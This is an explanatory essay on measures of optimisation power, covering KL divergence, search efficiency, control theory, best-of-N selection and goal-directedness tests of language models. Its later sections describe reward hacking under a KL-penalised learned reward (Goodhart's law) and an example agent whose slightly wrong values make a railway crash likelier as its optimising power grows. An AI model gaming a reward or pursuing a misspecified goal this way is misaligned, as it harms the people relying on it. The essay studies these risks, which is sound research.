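KL divergence can also measure evidence, which helps to explain the infinity. KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) is the average number of bits of evidence that each result gives for *P* over *Q* when the results come from *P*. In Garrabrant's direction, the results come from the baseline. If the alternative is a process that always gets the better outcome, a single worse outcome rules it out, so the average evidence is infinite. In the reverse direction, the results come from the process, and each one gives one bit of evidence because the better outcome is twice as probable under the process as under the baseline.

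The reverse direction is closer to Yudkowsky's idea, because it measures how surprising the process's results would be to someone who expected the baseline. It gives the same score as the ranking whenever a process secures the best outcome. But it fails the continuity requirement in the same way, because its score drops from 1.58 bits to 0.58 when two of three outcomes tie for best. Reversing the divergence for gains and keeping Garrabrant's version for losses would give finite scores at both ends of the table.

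### What slot machines show about the measure

Garrabrant's formula for gains also appears in the theory of **bandit problems**, which are about how to play several slot machines with unknown payouts. Garivier, Hadiji and colleagues (2018), in *KL-UCB-switch*, use it to state how often a player must try a worse machine before giving up on it. For any reasonable strategy, the average number of plays over a long game of *T* rounds is at least about:

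ln *T* / *K*

Here *K* is the smallest divergence between the worse machine's payouts and any distribution that pays more on average than the best machine. *K* is Garrabrant's score in nats, with the worse machine's payouts as the baseline and the best machine's average as the result achieved. If the worse machine pays out half the time and the best one 75% of the time, *K* is 0.144 nats (0.21 bits), so in a game of a million rounds the player must try the worse machine about 96 times. The lower the score, the more trials it takes to tell the baseline from something as good as the process.

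Garivier and colleagues assume that payouts are always between 0 and 1. Under that condition, the score in nats is at least twice the square of the gain, so a substantial gain can't get a negligible score. For example, a gain of 0.25 scores at least 0.125 nats, or 0.18 bits.

Without an upper limit on payouts, that guarantee no longer holds. Agrawal, Juneja and Glynn prove in *Optimal δ-Correct Best-Arm Selection for General Distributions* (2019) that if a distribution has no highest possible value, an arbitrarily small change can raise its average to any level, by adding a tiny chance of an enormous payout. For example, moving one billionth of the probability to an outcome worth ten trillion raises the average by about 10,000, but the divergence is only about 1.4 billionths of a bit. Garrabrant's measure therefore gives essentially zero to every finite gain if the baseline has no upper limit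 on utility. Agrawal and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming a known limit on how heavily extreme payouts can count, such as a limit on the average squared payout.

Armstrong's eight states show the effect of a very high limit. If the best state is worth ten trillion and the second best is worth 6, always reaching the second best scores −0.19 bits, because the baseline's one-in-eight chance of ten trillion is worth far more. If the second best is instead worth ten trillion minus one, always reaching it scores about 32 bits. The ranking gives two bits in both cases. Garrabrant's measure responds to the stakes, so a result that scores 32 bits can have a baseline probability of one in eight rather than one in 2³².

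### Do optimisers need utilities?

*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* argues that these difficulties cast doubt on defining optimisation by a ranking at all. In one of its examples, one agent has an even chance of reaching the best or third-best state, and another reaches either the second-best or the fourth-best. The paper says that a ranking alone can't compare them. That is true if the second agent reaches the second-best state 90% of the time. But if it does so half the time or less, the first agent is at least as likely to reach any given rank or better, so it has higher expected utility under any utilities consistent with the ranking.

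The post finds a similar problem with time, even when nothing is uncertain. Suppose one heater brings a room into the best temperature band at noon and then lets it cool, while another keeps it in the second-best band all day. An observer can't compare them by averaging the states over the day, because places in a ranking can't be averaged. Numbering the states 0, 1, 2 and so on would make an average possible, but the post calls this an unjustified hack.

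The observer could instead compare the states at one chosen time, or compare the best, worst or median state of the day. Using the best state favours a heater that gets the room just right once. Using the worst state favours a heater that prevents a decline. The observer could also require that the state never gets worse, but this would exclude anyone who accepts a loss now for a larger gain later, such as a farmer who sows grain instead of eating it.

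Converting each place in the ranking to bits gives the observer numbers to average and add up. According to the post, the best agent is then the one that earns the most reward, with bits as the reward, so the ranking no longer has any advantage over a system of values. The post includes much the same point about the counterfactual optimisation in Altair's follow-up *Draft*, which becomes a matter of maximising average value at a chosen time. Another problem is that, given the three outcomes, an agent that maximised its average bits would choose the even gamble over the certain 3, because the bits have replaced the utilities that someone cared about.

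Altair, who commented on the post, thinks only the later state matters, so he never adds up states over time. If an agent values having had a good morning, he argues, its memory of the morning is part of that later state. This works if the ranking covers the whole state of the world, but not if it covers only room temperatures, since a cold room at midnight contains no record of how warm it was at noon.

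Altair thinks that optimisation needs only a ranking of states, whereas agents need utilities to choose between actions with uncertain results. His examples of optimisers that aren't agents are natural selection and gradient descent, which trains most AI models by repeatedly adjusting their numbers in whichever direction reduces their errors. Neither process has to decide whether a 70% chance of D is worth more than a 60% chance of E. In a comment on *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, Altair accepts that a ranking doesn't define how bad a state is. Someone can add a measure of badness, but he hasn't needed one to analyse optimisation.

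Some readers of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* weren't convinced that the line is so sharp. One imagined a ball that gets stuck in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one and ten times as often as in a small one. The reader wondered whether these frequencies could serve as something like utilities, but saw that measuring the ball's optimisation against them would be circular. Another pointed out that an agent can choose between two gambles without comparing them, for instance at random. Altair's work assumes that each starting state leads to exactly one future, so the question of how often something happens doesn't arise.

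Altair describes what a process needs in order to optimise, while the criticism in *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* concerns what an observer needs in order to compare processes. Gravity can roll a ball into a hollow without any information about how deep the hollows are, but someone who has to choose between gravity and the machine that always finds the 32nd-lowest cell needs to know the depths.

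### Which version to use

The original score in bits is enough for a single definite result, such as a ball in a particular hollow or a finished chess game. It requires only a ranking of outcomes, so it also works for most results in biology and physics, where there is no natural way to assign utilities.

If outcomes vary and only their ranking is known, reporting how often a process reaches each level is safer than reporting only its average bits. A process that is at least as likely as another to reach each level is at least as good under any utilities that match the ranking. Otherwise, a higher average in bits doesn't show that a process is better.

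When the utilities are known, the gain in expected utility is enough for most practical purposes. Dividing it by the largest possible gain makes it easier to interpret, provided there is a best outcome and the baseline falls short of it. Someone who also needs a score in bits can use Yudkowsky's method of ranking plans by expected utility, if there is a definite list of plans.

KL divergence is more useful when the process changes probabilities without controlling the result, as a vaccine or an advertising campaign does. Garrabrant's version is suited to asking how many trials it would take to tell the baseline from something equally good, as long as utilities have a sensible upper limit. The reversed version is better for processes that may succeed every time.

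None of these versions allows a fair comparison between processes with different goals. A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two identical agents, one given an easy task and the other an impossible one. The agent with the easy task would probably score higher, although both are equally capable.

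## Accounting for effort, resources and knowledge

Someone who finds a bank password on a slip of paper can empty the account in a minute. If the password has 50 bits of entropy, a person typing at random has about one chance in 10¹⁵ of getting in, so the thief scores 50 bits. Anyone with the slip would get the same score, however intelligent they are, and even a genius without it would probably score zero. The score measures only how improbable a result was, so it doesn't reflect how hard the result was to get or how clever the process is.

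A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* argued that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely goals, so it wasn't clear what set intelligence apart. Another reader answered that wealth is a way of outsourcing intelligence. Someone who buys a phone, for example, is using the work of the engineers who designed it. This explains where the bits came from, but it also means that the buyer's own cleverness may have little to do with the score.

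A very high score can take almost no skill. In an example from early discussions of the measure, a program prints ten million bits, and the target is a string of alternating zeros and ones. Only two of the 2^10,000,000 possible strings alternate, so the program scores 9,999,999 bits, although a beginner could write it in one line. A composer who fills a file of the same size with a pleasant song will score less. If a million of the bits could take any value without an audible difference, at least 2^1,000,000 versions of the file would be equally pleasant, and the song would score at most nine million bits.

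A powerful process can also score low. The AI that enclosed a star to stop a single coin from landing heads scored slightly less than one bit, and a child who turned the coin over by hand would score the same. The task itself may limit the score. Another reader pointed out that intelligence can't help at fair roulette, helps slightly at blackjack and helps a great deal at chess.

Two tasks with the same odds of success by chance can differ in difficulty. A commenter in *How to measure optimisation power*, a LessWrong discussion from 2012, compared subtraction with a problem in logic. To subtract, a program finds the number that gives a certain total when added to a known number. To solve the logic problem, it marks each variable in a long formula as true or false so that the whole formula comes out true. If each answer is 1,000 binary digits long and only one is right, a program that solves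 either task scores 1,000 bits. Computers subtract quickly, but nobody knows a method that is fast for every large formula. The commenter concluded that the odds of succeeding by chance are a poor guide to how sophisticated an algorithm is.

### Exhaustive search with a deadline

An exhaustive search tries every possibility and keeps the best, so it always finds the top-ranked outcome eventually, without any insight. One participant in the same discussion objected that Yudkowsky's measure therefore gives the maximum score to a "brain-dead algorithm", since the definition doesn't include time or memory.

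The person who started the discussion replied that the score depends on the outcome a system achieves. If someone is going to smash an AI in a year, and it spends the whole year searching without acting, it scores zero. The objector answered that ten minutes of exhaustive search and ten years of it would then get different scores, so the measure isn't well defined until someone states the limits. Both largely accepted that this is a problem only when scoring an algorithm in the abstract, not when scoring a complete system, including its hardware and power supply.

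Suppose a lock has a 40-bit code and a machine tries a million codes a second. Trying them all takes almost 13 days, so given a fortnight the machine always opens the lock and scores 40 bits. Given an hour, it succeeds only about one time in 300 and scores 0.13 bits on average. Someone who knows the code scores 40 bits with either time limit. A time limit can therefore show that a method is slow, but only if the limit is short enough.

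Competition can also expose it. The participant who defended the measure thought a simple search would lose nearly all its power if capable rivals tried to stop it. Another suggested putting several optimisers in a room and seeing whose goal the room's final state best satisfies. That would give a useful ranking only if the stronger optimiser nearly always won.

### Difficulty and intelligence

Yudkowsky left difficulty out of the score. He thought that anyone who wanted to measure it should build a more complicated quantity, "impressiveness", on top of optimisation power. Difficulty depends on the searcher. An engineer might never think of a change to an animal's body that natural selection could reach through one mutation, but can make a design change that would need a thousand mutations at once. He wrote in *Measuring Optimization Power* that measuring how impressive a solution is to people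 requires knowing a good deal about how people narrow down a search.

A later commenter on the essay admitted confusing power with effort for years. The commenter describes power as what we observe when other minds change the world and we don't care how they search. Effort, in the commenter's view, depends on the method and is something like the number of rounds of search multiplied by the resources each round uses.

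Yudkowsky also distinguished intelligence from the score. He defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", and told the reader who had asked about wealth that he did not equate it with a number of bits in some arbitrary domain. The word "efficient" excludes exhaustive search and the AI that encloses a star for the sake of a coin, and "cross-domain" excludes the program that prints alternating bits, Deep Blue, and the thief who could not rob a different bank.

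Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence covers the second half of this definition, since it adds up performance over many environments. It doesn't cover the first half because, as Takahashi and Hayashi note, it leaves out physical resources. An agent that used a million times as much energy to earn the same rewards would get the same score.

### Dividing the score by its cost

The word "power" may have caused some of the confusion. In physics, work is force multiplied by distance, and power is work divided by time. *Preliminary Thoughts on Quantifying Optimisation*, a LessWrong post, argues that the score in bits resembles work. Bits per second would be closer to power, and one could also calculate bits per joule or per arithmetic operation.

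Suppose two robots each score ten bits for carrying a ball to the lowest of 1,024 cells. The first takes five seconds and uses 200 joules, while the second takes 20 seconds and uses 50 joules.

| Robot | Bits per second | Bits per joule |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.05 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Neither is more efficient in general, so anyone using such a ratio has to decide which cost matters.

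One reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* complained that the score ignores the number of tries and how many of them have to happen one after another. Dividing the score by the number of tries would be misleading, though, because the same method can get very different ratios on different targets. Blind guessing takes about 1,000 tries to find a 10-bit target and about a million to find a 20-bit target, so it gets 0.01 bits per try on the first and 0.00002 on the second.

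A fairer calculation divides the number of tries that blind guessing would need by the number the process used, and takes the logarithm. Blind guessing, with repeats allowed, takes 1,024 tries on average to find the lowest cell. A search that checks every cell once takes about 512, so it is twice as fast and has an advantage of one bit. A robot that goes straight to that cell has an advantage of ten bits, although all three methods reach the same ten-bit outcome.

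### Amoebas and flatworms against blind search

Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, use this kind of ratio to measure the intelligence of living things without assuming that they have brains. They call it search efficiency:

*K* = log₁₀ (cost of a blind search / cost of the organism's search)

The two searches can be compared by time, energy or any other resource they both use up. A *K* of zero means the organism does no better than chance, and each extra unit means it is ten times as efficient. One unit is about 3.32 bits.

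Chis-Ciure and Levin's first example is *Dictyostelium*, an amoeba that follows a chemical trail to food ten cell lengths away. They estimate, from measurements of how amoebas wander without a trail, that a random walk over this distance would take 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. Following the trail takes about 100 seconds, so the amoeba is 150 to 200 times as fast as chance, which gives a *K* of about 2.2 to 2.3, or 7.2 to 7.6 bits. Another standard formula for the random walk would halve this advantage but lower *K* only to about 1.9 to 2.

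The second example is a flatworm that can regrow its head. In most worms, barium chloride in the water destroys the head within about three days, but by day 37 they have grown a new one that tolerates the chemical. About 2,700 genes differ in activity between the new head and an ordinary one. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that the worm had to find the right combination of ten of these genes, out of about 5.6 × 10²⁷ possible combinations. If 100,000 stem cells each tried a new one every 30 hours, testing them all would take 1.9 × 10²⁰ years. The worm's *K* is therefore about 21, or 70 bits.

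They describe this as a minimum, because they counted only genes known to respond and assumed that all the stem cells search at once. But nobody measured the figure of ten genes, and repeating their calculation with smaller numbers gives very different values.

| Genes that must change | Time for a blind search | *K* |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46 days | 0.1 |
| 5 | 41 million years | 8.6 |
| 10 | 1.9 × 10²⁰ years | 21 |

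If two genes were enough, the worm would be barely faster than chance. The calculation also assumes that only one combination works. Chis-Ciure and Levin accept that *K* is only as good as its model of blind search, and they see an advantage in people having to state their assumptions to use the formula. The amoeba's figure is much more reliable because it comes from measured movements.

Gravity also scores well on this measure. On a straight slope of 100 steps with a wall at the top, a ball that moved one step up or down at random would take 10,000 steps on average to get from top to bottom, while one that rolls straight down takes 100. The rolling ball's *K* is therefore 2, close to the amoeba's. Chis-Ciure and Levin define intelligence as an ability to reach goals despite unforeseen obstacles, which a ball mostly lacks, but their calculation for the amoeba doesn't include any obstacles.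 A high *K* shows that something searches efficiently in one setting, so it needs to be combined with tests in which the setting changes.

### Energy and irreversible information

Physics sets a natural scale for bits per joule. According to a principle named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, erasing one bit of memory at room temperature releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. Takahashi and Hayashi turn this into a yardstick of about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule, for machines that reuse their memory. They define **empowerment per joule** by adding an energy cost to the formula for empowerment:

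empowerment per joule = maximum over *p*(*a*) of *I*(*A*; *O*) / average energy cost of the actions

Here *A* is a whole sequence of actions and *O* is what the agent observes afterwards. Suppose the robot that can put a ball in any of the 1,024 cells uses 100 joules whichever cell it chooses. Its empowerment is ten bits, so it gets 0.1 bits per joule. If it would have used 80 joules standing idle, and we count only the extra energy, it gets 0.5 bits per joule.

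Takahashi and Hayashi accept either way of counting if people report which one they used, but for robots they recommend the total, including the energy for sensors and computing. They also warn that the ratio becomes unreliable when some actions, such as waiting, use almost no energy. It is then better to report how much empowerment a fixed amount of energy provides.

Where we draw the boundary of the machine matters as much when counting resources as it does when choosing a baseline. Takahashi and Hayashi prove that a machine supplied with blank memory could copy any number of bits while releasing as little heat as one likes, provided it works slowly enough. Its efficiency would look unlimited only because the energy used to blank the memory was spent outside the machine and left out of the count.

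They propose a separate measure for learning and try it on two language models trained on the same text. The larger model predicts new text better, saving about 0.45 bits per token (a word or part of a word). Over a billion tokens, the total saving is about 0.1 bits for each extra joule used in training, about 21 orders of magnitude below the yardstick. Testing on two billion tokens would double this figure even though neither model had learned more, so such numbers are useful only for comparing systems on the same test.

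Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, puts physical work on top of the fraction and information underneath:

intelligence = goal-directed work / information irreversibly processed

The result is in joules of work per nat of information processed irreversibly. A system processes information irreversibly when it merges previously distinct states, as a computer does when it erases a file. The work includes everything the system's actions set off in its surroundings, minus what would have happened if it had stayed passive, so a machine gets no credit for a landslide that was already under way.

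It does get credit for a landslide that it triggers, which brings back the problem of the fool with the password. Suppose a timer erases one bit (0.69 nats) when it opens a dam's sluice gate, and the water releases a billion joules. If releasing the water was the goal, the timer's intelligence is 1.4 billion joules per nat. Fagan intends the measure to count large effects of small interventions, such as flipping one bit to start a large automated process. But in such cases the measure mostly reflects how much energy was already stored.

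Gravity has zero empowerment, so it scores zero bits per joule. But Fagan's fraction has no finite value for a process that does nothing irreversible, such as a planet's frictionless orbit, because the denominator is zero.

### How much one observed bit can unlock

The thief needed only 50 bits of information to get into the bank account, which raises the question of how much a process must observe to steer the world. Wentworth once conjectured that observing n extra bits lets a system perform at most n extra bits of optimisation. As with goal revelation, he measured optimisation by how much the outcome reveals about the system's randomly assigned goal.

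Suppose a lamp has two switches and is on only when they are in different positions. You control one of them and can't see the other, which is equally likely to be up or down. Whatever you do, the lamp will be on half the time, so you perform zero bits of optimisation. If you can see the other switch, you can turn the lamp on or off as you please, so observing one bit lets you perform one bit of optimisation.

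One counterexample to Wentworth's conjecture is a machine that displays any million-bit message you give it, but only if you also enter a random 50-bit password. You can convey about a billionth of a bit on average if you have to guess the password, but a million bits if you have seen it. Observing 50 bits therefore makes a million bits of optimisation possible, and Wentworth accepted that the conjecture was false.

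Knowing a single bit can also greatly increase how much someone can convey. Suppose the machine takes 101-bit numbers and displays only the even ones or only the odd ones, depending on a coin toss. Someone who knows the result can convey 100 bits each time, but without it about half their messages will fail and they can convey only about 50. One observed bit probably can't do much more than double the total, because a system that can't see the bit could guess it and be right half the time. This argument is rough and doesn't set an exact limit, since in the lamp example one bit raised the total from zero to one.

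Some readers thought the lock example was unfair. One pointed out that a stolen password is useless to someone who knows nothing about the bank, so the thief's existing knowledge should count as well. Another worked through a simplified world made of bits and found that a full list of the rules needed to use a lock would contain more information than the optimisation it allowed. But rules can often be written compactly. An instruction to copy a million bits is hardly longer than an instruction to copy ten, and the laws of physics are regular in the same way. A little knowledge can therefore allow a lot of optimisation, if somebody or something has already arranged the world to make that possible.

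### The limits of control by feedback

Engineers distinguish two kinds of control. A thermostat uses feedback, because what it does depends on a measurement of the room. A hand brake does the same thing whatever the car is doing. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on how much feedback can add, measured by how far a controller reduces the uncertainty (entropy) about a system's state:

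reduction with feedback ≤ largest reduction without looking + information gathered

Suppose Yudkowsky's world-saving switch is equally likely to be in either position. Forcing it to position 1 removes one bit of uncertainty, even if nobody looks at it first. If you can only flip the switch or leave it alone, flipping it blindly leaves the odds even, so the first term on the right is zero. If you look first, you gather one bit of information and can remove one bit of uncertainty. If your reading is wrong one time in ten, you gather 0.53 bits and can remove no more than that.

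This helps to explain how gravity can score well without sensors. A ball that is equally likely to start in any of the 1,024 cells of a smooth bowl always comes to rest in the lowest one. With friction's help, gravity removes ten bits of uncertainty without observing anything, as the operation that forces the switch does. A robot on flat ground that can only move the ball a chosen distance in a chosen direction must first learn all ten bits of the ball's starting position to put it in a definite cell.

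The limit applies to how predictable the outcome is, not to whether it meets the goal. A machine that always put the ball in the highest cell would also remove ten bits of uncertainty, even if the target was the lowest cell. Touchette and Lloyd regard reducing uncertainty as necessary for control, but only part of it.

The million-bit message is consistent with their limit because, as Touchette and Lloyd (2004) explain in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, the first term is the largest reduction possible from *any* starting situation. That includes one in which the password is already certain, where a blind action could set all million bits of the display. The limit is therefore about a million bits plus 50. In the real situation, where the password is unknown, each of the 50 observed bits removes about 20,000 more bits of uncertainty than the best blind action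 would. The one-for-one rule holds only when blind actions are no more effective from any other starting point, as with the switch that you can only flip or leave.

Some systems become less predictable unless a controller keeps observing them. If every available action doubles the range of positions the system might occupy, the controller has to gather at least one bit of information per step to stop the uncertainty from growing. Touchette and Lloyd simulated a simple formula whose output jumps chaotically between 0 and 1. A controller that made small corrections held the output near 0.74 for 100 steps. As soon as they switched the controller off, the output became erratic again.

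The proven limit covers one round of observing and acting. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) points out that the version for several rounds is very weak. That version adds up the information gathered in each round but leaves out the connection between earlier measurements and later actions, so some strategies may exceed the total. For example, a thermostat uses this connection when it sets the heating based on how quickly the room cooled last night.

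## Measuring optimisation in trained AI models

An experimenter can get a baseline for a language model by asking it the same question a thousand times and collecting the answers, which vary because the model picks each token partly at random. The experimenter can then select among the answers, or train the model further, and measure how far the results move. For natural selection, the baseline has to be imagined, because nobody can rerun the history of life without it.

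### Picking the best of N answers

In **best-of-N selection**, a model writes N answers, a scoring program ranks them and the user sees only the best. For N = 16, the best answer has 4.9 bits of optimisation power on average. Taking the logarithm of the number of answers gives a lower figure, log₂ 16 = 4 bits. The KL divergence of the chosen answers from the model's ordinary ones is lower still, at 2.65 bits.

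To see why, let *u* be the share of the model's ordinary answers that rank at least as high as the chosen one, so that the score is −log₂ *u*. If there are no ties, *u* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 for a single random answer. Choosing the best of N multiplies the probability of each value by:

*N*(1 − *u*)^(*N* − 1)

Picking the best of 16 answers makes the very best answers 16 times as likely and a middle-ranked one 2,048 times less likely.

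- log₂ *N* is the logarithm of the largest multiplier, which applies only at the very top of the ranking.
- The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the multiplier over the chosen answers, which works out at ln *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N* nats. It is below log₂ *N* because most chosen answers are good but not the very best.
- The average score is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N* nats. It is higher because it includes luck. A one-in-a-million answer scores 20 bits, but the selection made it only 16 times as likely, which accounts for just four of them.

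| Answers | Average score in bits | log₂ N | KL divergence in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.01 | 2 | 0.92 |
| 16 | 4.88 | 4 | 2.65 |
| 256 | 8.84 | 8 | 6.56 |

The top row is a blind pick, so its score is entirely luck. The average score measures how good the chosen answer is, the KL divergence measures how much the selection changed the model's behaviour, and log₂ *N* counts the doublings needed to go from one answer to *N*.

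The formulas fail if the model repeats itself. If it always gives the same answer, the KL divergence is zero however many copies the program compares. The bits also measure optimisation for whatever the scoring program ranks highly, so if the program prefers long answers, the user gets 4.9 bits of optimisation for length.

### An experiment on small transformers

In spring 2024, an independent researcher tried to measure optimisation in very small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, and posted the results on LessWrong. The models first learned to predict a sequence of whole numbers that alternated between 0 to 7 and 8 to 15. A fixed rule determined each number from the previous sixteen, except for 2% that were random.

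In the next phase of training, the model chose a high number and the rule supplied the low number that followed. The researcher reinforced the model's choice whenever that low number was 0, 2, 4 or 6, so the model had to choose each number for its effect on the next one. The researcher repeated this phase with a narrower target (0 and 4) and a wider one (everything except 3 and 7), using five models at each of four sizes, from 18,000 to 402,000 parameters.

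The researcher then estimated each model's optimisation by random sampling, known as a Monte Carlo method:

1. Give the model 200 sequences, let it respond to each, and calculate the entropy of the low numbers that follow.
2. Take its response to one sequence, attach that response to all the sequences, and calculate the entropy of the results. Do the same with its other responses and average the entropies.
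3. Subtract the first entropy from this average.

In step 2 the model can't adapt to the current sequence, so the measure counts only what the model gains by adapting. A model that always gave the same number would score zero. The measure is close to Touchette and Lloyd's comparison of control with and without feedback.

In all three versions of the task, the models did far better than chance, and larger models succeeded more often. Measured optimisation also rose with size. The researcher worked out how much optimisation to expect from a model with a success rate *s*, when a share *p* of the possible outcomes count as successes:

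optimisation = *s* ln(*s* / *p*) + (1 − *s*) ln[(1 − *s*) / (1 − *p*)]

This is the KL divergence of the new odds of success from the old ones, as in the reversed version of Garrabrant's measure. The formula assumes that all outcomes would be equally likely if the model couldn't react, and that when it can react, each successful outcome is as likely as any other, and so is each failure. The formula predicted the measurements well, although the measurements for some models were slightly below the predicted value, which shouldn't happen if the assumptions hold.

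The experiment was most informative when a model showed more optimisation than its success rate required. Suppose six of the eight low numbers count as successes, and a model produces a 2 (a success) 85% of the time and a 3 (a failure) otherwise. Its success rate implies only 0.03 nats, but its actual optimisation is 1.66 nats because it is steering toward two particular numbers. The researcher used this excess to identify which target a model had trained on. Models trained on the narrow target often did well on the four-number target, sometimes better than models of similar size trained for it, but their excess optimisation showed that they had trained on the narrow one.

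Like Touchette and Lloyd's limit, the measure describes how predictable the results are, not whether they meet the goal. The comparison with the formula works only for tasks with a clear success or failure. The researcher also had the models estimate their own optimisation from their predictions, and those trained on narrower targets underestimated it.

### Later measures

The two-outcome formula reappears in a more ambitious proposal. Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as how much a system raises the probability of outcomes that are rare but valid:

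lift = (new probability − baseline probability) / baseline probability

For text, "valid" might mean grammatical, coherent and relevant, so random noise doesn't score highly just for being improbable. If a valid outcome has a 1 in 1,024 chance under the baseline and the system always produces one, the lift is 1,023. Adding 1 and taking the base-2 logarithm gives ten bits, the same as Yudkowsky's score. Chattopadhyay proves that the system's KL divergence from the baseline is at least the value given by the two-outcome formula. He applies the measure to systems ranging from passive matter, which scores zero, to GPT-5 and human writers.

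Chattopadhyay also argues that a high lift requires an accurate internal model of the world that includes the system itself. Under the supporting theorem, a system that can make outcomes at most 16 times as likely, and whose model picks out only half of the rare valid outcomes, has a lift of at most 7.5. But the theorem assumes that the system can't raise the probability of the outcomes its model misses. That assumption is much of what Chattopadhyay needs to show, since a process with no model at all might still make some rare outcomes more likely.

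Astorga, Seedat and van der Schaar (2026), in *Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces*, instead make the target smaller and see whether language models keep up. Their tasks include planning a delivery route, where each extra stop multiplies the number of routes but a computer can still check a route's length quickly. They prove a limit on how often any reasoner can find the best solution:

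success rate ≤ (bits learned about the solution + 1) / log₂(number of candidates)

If 2⁴⁰ candidate routes are equally likely to be the best and a model has learned ten bits about which one is, the model can succeed at most 27.5% of the time. It has to learn more to keep the same success rate as the task grows.

They also estimate a model's "effective branching factor", roughly how many tries it needs per good solution. One could compare this with blind search, as Chis-Ciure and Levin did for the amoeba.

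### How goal-directed are language models?

In spring 2025, Everitt and colleagues applied their measure of goal-directedness to eight language models. A score of 1 means that a model fully uses its abilities. Most models scored below 1, even though the tasks involved at most five blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but then continued with only one measurement.

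Difficulty alone did not explain the gap. In one task, the models had to build two towers of similar height while 20% of their actions went wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia text sometimes interrupted them. No model did this perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close to using their full abilities. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified tower but did no better than other models on the whole task, so its goal-directedness was lower. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse.

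The models ranked in much the same order across the tasks, which suggests that the tests measure something stable. But the tests cover only the goal in the prompt. A model whose training also rewarded short answers might stop measuring early for that reason. All these models are now old, so the method is more useful than the ranking.

More recent work suggests that models still leave some of their knowledge unused. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) extracted estimates of how good each action was from three models' internal activity, then steered the models toward the actions with higher estimates. All three models did better, both in a grid world and in a simulated online shop. The estimates helped in the shop even though they ranked pairs of actions correctly only about 80% of the time.

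Arghal and colleagues also decoded a rough map of the maze from the internal activity of the model they had tested, including its own position and the goal's. The model's moves mostly agreed with this map, so some of its mistakes may come from a wrong belief about the maze rather than a weak pull toward the goal. The model was also drawn to useless keys, which was a different kind of fault. When two routes were equally short and one contained a key, the model picked up the key 67% of the time. It reached the goal in 71% of these mazes, compared with 76% of identical mazes without a key.

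Stating a goal is weaker evidence of optimisation than acting on it. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) examined the plans that models wrote while playing the board game Risk. Gemini mentioned the final objective in 58.5% of its plans, Claude in 3.1% and GPT-5.1 in 0.4%. Models gained an average of 5.2 territories on turns when they mentioned the objective and 4.1 on other turns. However, most of the mentions came from Gemini, which mentioned the objective more often when it was already winning, so the difference doesn't show that mentioning it helped.

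*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to measure agents, divides goal-directed behaviour into intentionality, goal complexity, execution, resilience and adaptation. The experiments support treating these separately, because a model can carry out a plan well even when it has gathered too little information to choose a good one.

### KL divergence as a measure of training pressure

Developers often train language models on a learned reward. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model then trains to get high marks from it. Because this reward model is imperfect, the language model may find strange answers that get high marks but that nobody would like. To discourage this, developers subtract a penalty:

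training reward = learned reward − λ × KL(trained model ‖ original model)

The original model is the baseline, and λ sets how strongly the trained model is penalised for moving away from it. To estimate the divergence, developers sample answers from the trained model and calculate how probable those answers are under the original model. The penalty is therefore largest for answers that the original would almost never give. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* traces this method to dialogue systems in 2017, before large language models, and calls the divergence the "optimization distance".

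The number of training steps is a poor measure of optimisation pressure, because a thousand steps may change one model greatly and another hardly at all. KL divergence, already used as a penalty in training, became a unit of this pressure because it depends only on how the answers changed. It puts different training runs and best-of-N selection on one scale.

The scale doesn't show whether the change was useful. If a model used to open one answer in 1,000 with a certain phrase and learns to open every answer with it, the model has moved about ten bits, even if its answers are no better. As with Garrabrant's measure, a small divergence can matter a great deal if it makes an extremely good or bad outcome slightly more likely.

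The worry about high pressure is a case of **Goodhart's law**, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) cite experiments with GPT-3 models in which the loss from over-optimising followed regular mathematical patterns. They themselves study what happens as optimising power grows without limit.

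### When a nearly correct goal leads to disaster

Cross and colleagues define an **optimiser** as a rule that takes a target, a starting probability distribution and a level of power *k*, and returns a new distribution. It must meet four conditions:

1. With zero power, nothing changes.
2. More power never lowers the target's average value.
3. As power grows without limit, a result close to the best possible becomes certain.
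4. The target's average value also approaches the best possible.

The last two are equivalent when values have upper and lower limits, as they do in all the paper's results. One example is the **Boltzmann optimiser**, where *p* is the starting distribution and *g* is the agent's valuation of each state:

new probability of *x* = *p*(*x*) × e^(*k* *g*(*x*)) / Σ *p*(*y*) × e^(*k* *g*(*y*))

Training with a KL penalty leads to the same formula, with *k* equal to 1/λ, if it finds the best possible policy. The power *k* isn't measured in bits. The conditions would still hold if *k*² replaced *k*, so a value of *k* means little until someone works out how far it moves the distribution.

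Cross and colleagues describe an agent that controls two railway switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0. The last setting causes a crash. The agent agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1. The table applies the Boltzmann optimiser to this example, with invented starting probabilities of 1% for the crash and 33% for each of the other three settings.

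| Power *k* | KL divergence from the start, in bits | Chance of a crash | Average value to the agent | Average value to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1% | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 3% | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 1.05 | 7% | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 1.72 | 18% | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 40 | 3.79 | 62% | 0.96 | 0.34 |
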